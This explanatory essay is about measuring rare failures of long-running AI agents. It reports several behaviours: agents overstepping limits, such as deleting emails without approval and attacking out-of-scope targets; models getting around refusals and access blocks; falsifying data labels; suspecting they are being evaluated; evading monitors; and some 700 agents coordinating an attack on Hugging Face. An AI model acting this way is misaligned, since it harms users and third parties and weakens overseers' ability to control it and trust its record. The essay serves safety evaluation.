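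Chen used very short summaries, so the 30% is not an estimate for typical products. In a separate test, violations rose from 7% to 28% as the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15. The increase also depended on the kind of rule. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for an organisation's own rules but only 6 for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, which models often follow without instructions. A developer who tests only the general norms could easily miss the problem.

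Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found the same weakness in longer histories. They asked an agent built on GPT-OSS-120B to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but after compaction it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them when sent a message such as "continue". In 28 of those 30, the compaction summary had left out the restriction.

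Repeating the restriction after compaction lowered the number to 13, but not back to zero. A likely reason is that some summaries had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. Evaluators should therefore check the summary's description of the task as well as its list of rules.

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues added restrictions to histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. A separate program kept over 90% by extracting the restrictions and putting them back after the summary.

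Compaction may not explain every lapse. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 had an 11.5% rate of breaking safety constraints set many turns earlier, even though no one was trying to mislead it.

### Side effects outside the task

To count unwanted side effects, an evaluator has to decide what the user authorized. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses an "effective mandate", which covers whatever a reasonable user would think they had approved. An AI judge scores how far the agent went beyond this mandate, based on how important the affected systems are, whether the effects reach beyond the agent's workspace, and whether the full list of changes would surprise the user. Deleting a failing test counts against the agent, but asking too many questions does not. An agent that only asked questions would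 therefore get a perfect score, so the evaluator should also report how much of the work the agent completed.

Stating an agent's mandate in the prompt makes it clear but can spoil the test. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) argues that the agent then only has to match its actions to the statement, without working out the limits for itself. The researchers used the benchmark's 500 harmless tasks for about 7,500 runs with four coding agents. When they removed the statement of scope, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

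AISI got a similar result with GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks. The model attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Clear limits evidently help, but users often leave them unstated, so a test should include both kinds of prompt and report the results separately.

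OpenAI also tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. The table shows the share of runs with unwanted outcomes, first without and then with a policy on when the model should ask for approval.

| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
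| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data disclosure | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its lead was smaller with the policy, which users get by default. The policy did not reduce Astra's data disclosures. OpenAI deliberately made these tasks difficult, so the percentages are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often models fail in office work.

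Other developers have the same problem. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions.

### What an agent does when something blocks it

Long runs give an agent more chances to hit an obstacle, such as a missing permission. In *Permission Denied* (2026), coding agents worked under strict security settings, and a third of the trials (675 of 2,051) had at least one blocked action. In trials that ran into the network block, agents were refused 10.5 times on average. A high count doesn't prove bad behaviour, since an agent may be retrying a download, so the evaluator has to look at what the agent tried next.

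OpenAI ran two tests that started just after a refusal. In the first, a second model had rejected a command as unsafe and told the agent not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the rejection in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the second, the obstacle was a warning or an access error from the environment. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes in the second test were mostly low, but the first test alone would have suggested that Astra respects every refusal.

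Both tests begin at the refusal, so they don't show how an agent behaves after hours of failure. Another OpenAI test comes closer, using the hardest problems from a cybersecurity benchmark and planting an easier target that was off limits. Sol made a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra left it alone. OpenAI cautions that the result covers only two planted services in one kind of task.

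### Harm per action and harm per run

If an agent makes 100 runs of 1,000 actions each, and 100 of the 100,000 actions are harmful, the rate per action is 0.1%. That rate is the same whether all the harmful actions occur in one run or one occurs in every run. If each run serves a different user, the first case affects one user and the second affects all 100. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both how often runs contain any violation and which steps and tools the violations involve.

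The risk of harm also grows with run length. If each action independently has a 0.01% chance of causing harm, the pass@k formula gives a 0.2% chance of at least one harmful action in a run of 20 actions and a 39% chance in a run of 5,000. Real failures tend to cluster, so this calculation can't replace long test runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes Vending-Bench, in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business over runs of more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly off course and rarely recovered. An average over all runs would hide these failures.

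OpenAI's largest safety comparison tested only a small part of each run, the final turn. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company, kept the earlier conversation unchanged, and had each model produce a new final turn. A monitor then looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%).

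A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. But Astra continued from work that other models had mostly done, so the test can't show whether Astra's own small deviations build up over a run. The monitor also relied on the model's written reasoning, where OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour. Some of the drop could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

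### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose an evaluator makes 300 runs and sees no incident. If the true rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

When the number of clean runs, n, is large, the limit is close to 3/n. The table applies this limit to 10,000 runs in real use. The costs assume $300 per test run, the spending cap for each attempt in Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark.

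| Test runs without an incident | Highest compatible rate | Incidents in 10,000 real runs at that rate | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 | $9,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | $90,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | $900,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | $9 million |

After 300 clean runs, a developer can't rule out ten incidents in the next 1,000, though the true incident rate may be far lower.

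Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found a failure about this rare. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, an evaluator who did 300 runs would have had a 60% chance of seeing no falsification.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the tests resemble real use. The second assumption is doubtful if a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it. In 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one effort setting and 50.6% at the highest, Astra's reasoning included the idea that it might be under evaluation. Apollo therefore doesn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model either way. More runs of the same test would tighten the statistical limit but wouldn't solve this problem.

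### Groups of agents

A test of one agent can't reveal what many agents will do together. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

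Rare behaviour is also more likely to start in a larger group. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of inviting others to break the rules, there is a 74% chance that none of 300 single-agent tests will reveal it. In a group of 1,200 agents, there is a 70% chance that at least one will invite others, who may then join. In the July incident, one agent set up the main channel, and more than 50 were using it within a few hours.

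OpenAI has since tested how a single agent responds to a simulated message board filled with improper instructions. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and followed them in none. The test measures how easily messages influence an agent, but no group could form because the messages were written in advance. OpenAI also says its measurements don't cover communication between agents that work for the same user in the same Codex harness, which it had noticed in internal testing. Many of the agent teams that developers now build are set up this way.

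A safety test for a team of agents has to run the whole team, with the same tools and shared records it will have in deployment. Agents that influence one another are not independent, so a run with 1,200 agents counts as one observation. To bound the rate of group incidents at 1%, an evaluator would need 300 team runs without an incident, or 30,000 agent runs for a team of 100. That will usually be too expensive, but developers can at least run teams of 1, 10 and 100 agents and check whether incidents per agent rise with team size.

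### Gradual deployment as part of the test

Tests before release can't rule out rare failures at a reasonable cost, so developers also have to learn from real use. If 1% of runs fail and a developer allows 100,000 at once, about 1,000 may fail before anyone understands the problem. If the developer starts with 1,000 monitored runs, the first failure should come after about 100, and the developer can pause.

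If all 1,000 runs are clean, the highest incident rate compatible with that result falls to 0.3%, assuming the monitor catches every incident. If it catches only half, the limit is 0.6%, because some incidents may have gone undetected. Developers should therefore test their monitors with planted incidents before relying on a clean record. These tests are particularly important for Astra because OpenAI found that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to.

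OpenAI initially restricted access to Astra inside the company before giving it to more staff, and it monitors all of the model's tool use, both internally and after release. Its July account reports no serious circumvention in the weeks after the long-running model returned to limited use, but it doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate a rate.

When real use becomes the test, people who never agreed to take part may bear the consequences. Limiting access to employees reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. OpenAI quickly closed the model's public post in the NanoGPT contest, but several participants had already seen it. The post did no obvious harm, but if the model had posted a confidential file, OpenAI could not have recalled it.

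A long period without a serious accident can also create false confidence. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi argues that the absence of a disaster is only modest evidence of low risk while models keep becoming more capable. Accident-free runs of an older model are weak evidence that a newer model capable of more damage is safe.

Gradual deployment is reasonable when people can notice and undo the agent's mistakes, such as an unwanted change to a file with a backup. Even one incident may be too many if nobody can undo the damage, so the developer has to keep the agent away from systems where that could happen. Access can expand as evidence accumulates, but the possible harm at each stage should be small enough for the developer to repair.

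Outside investigators can help determine whether an incident was an isolated failure. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs caused the agents' behaviour, whether they might have done something worse under other conditions, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A developer that wants to use the findings before expanding access again would have to wait that long.
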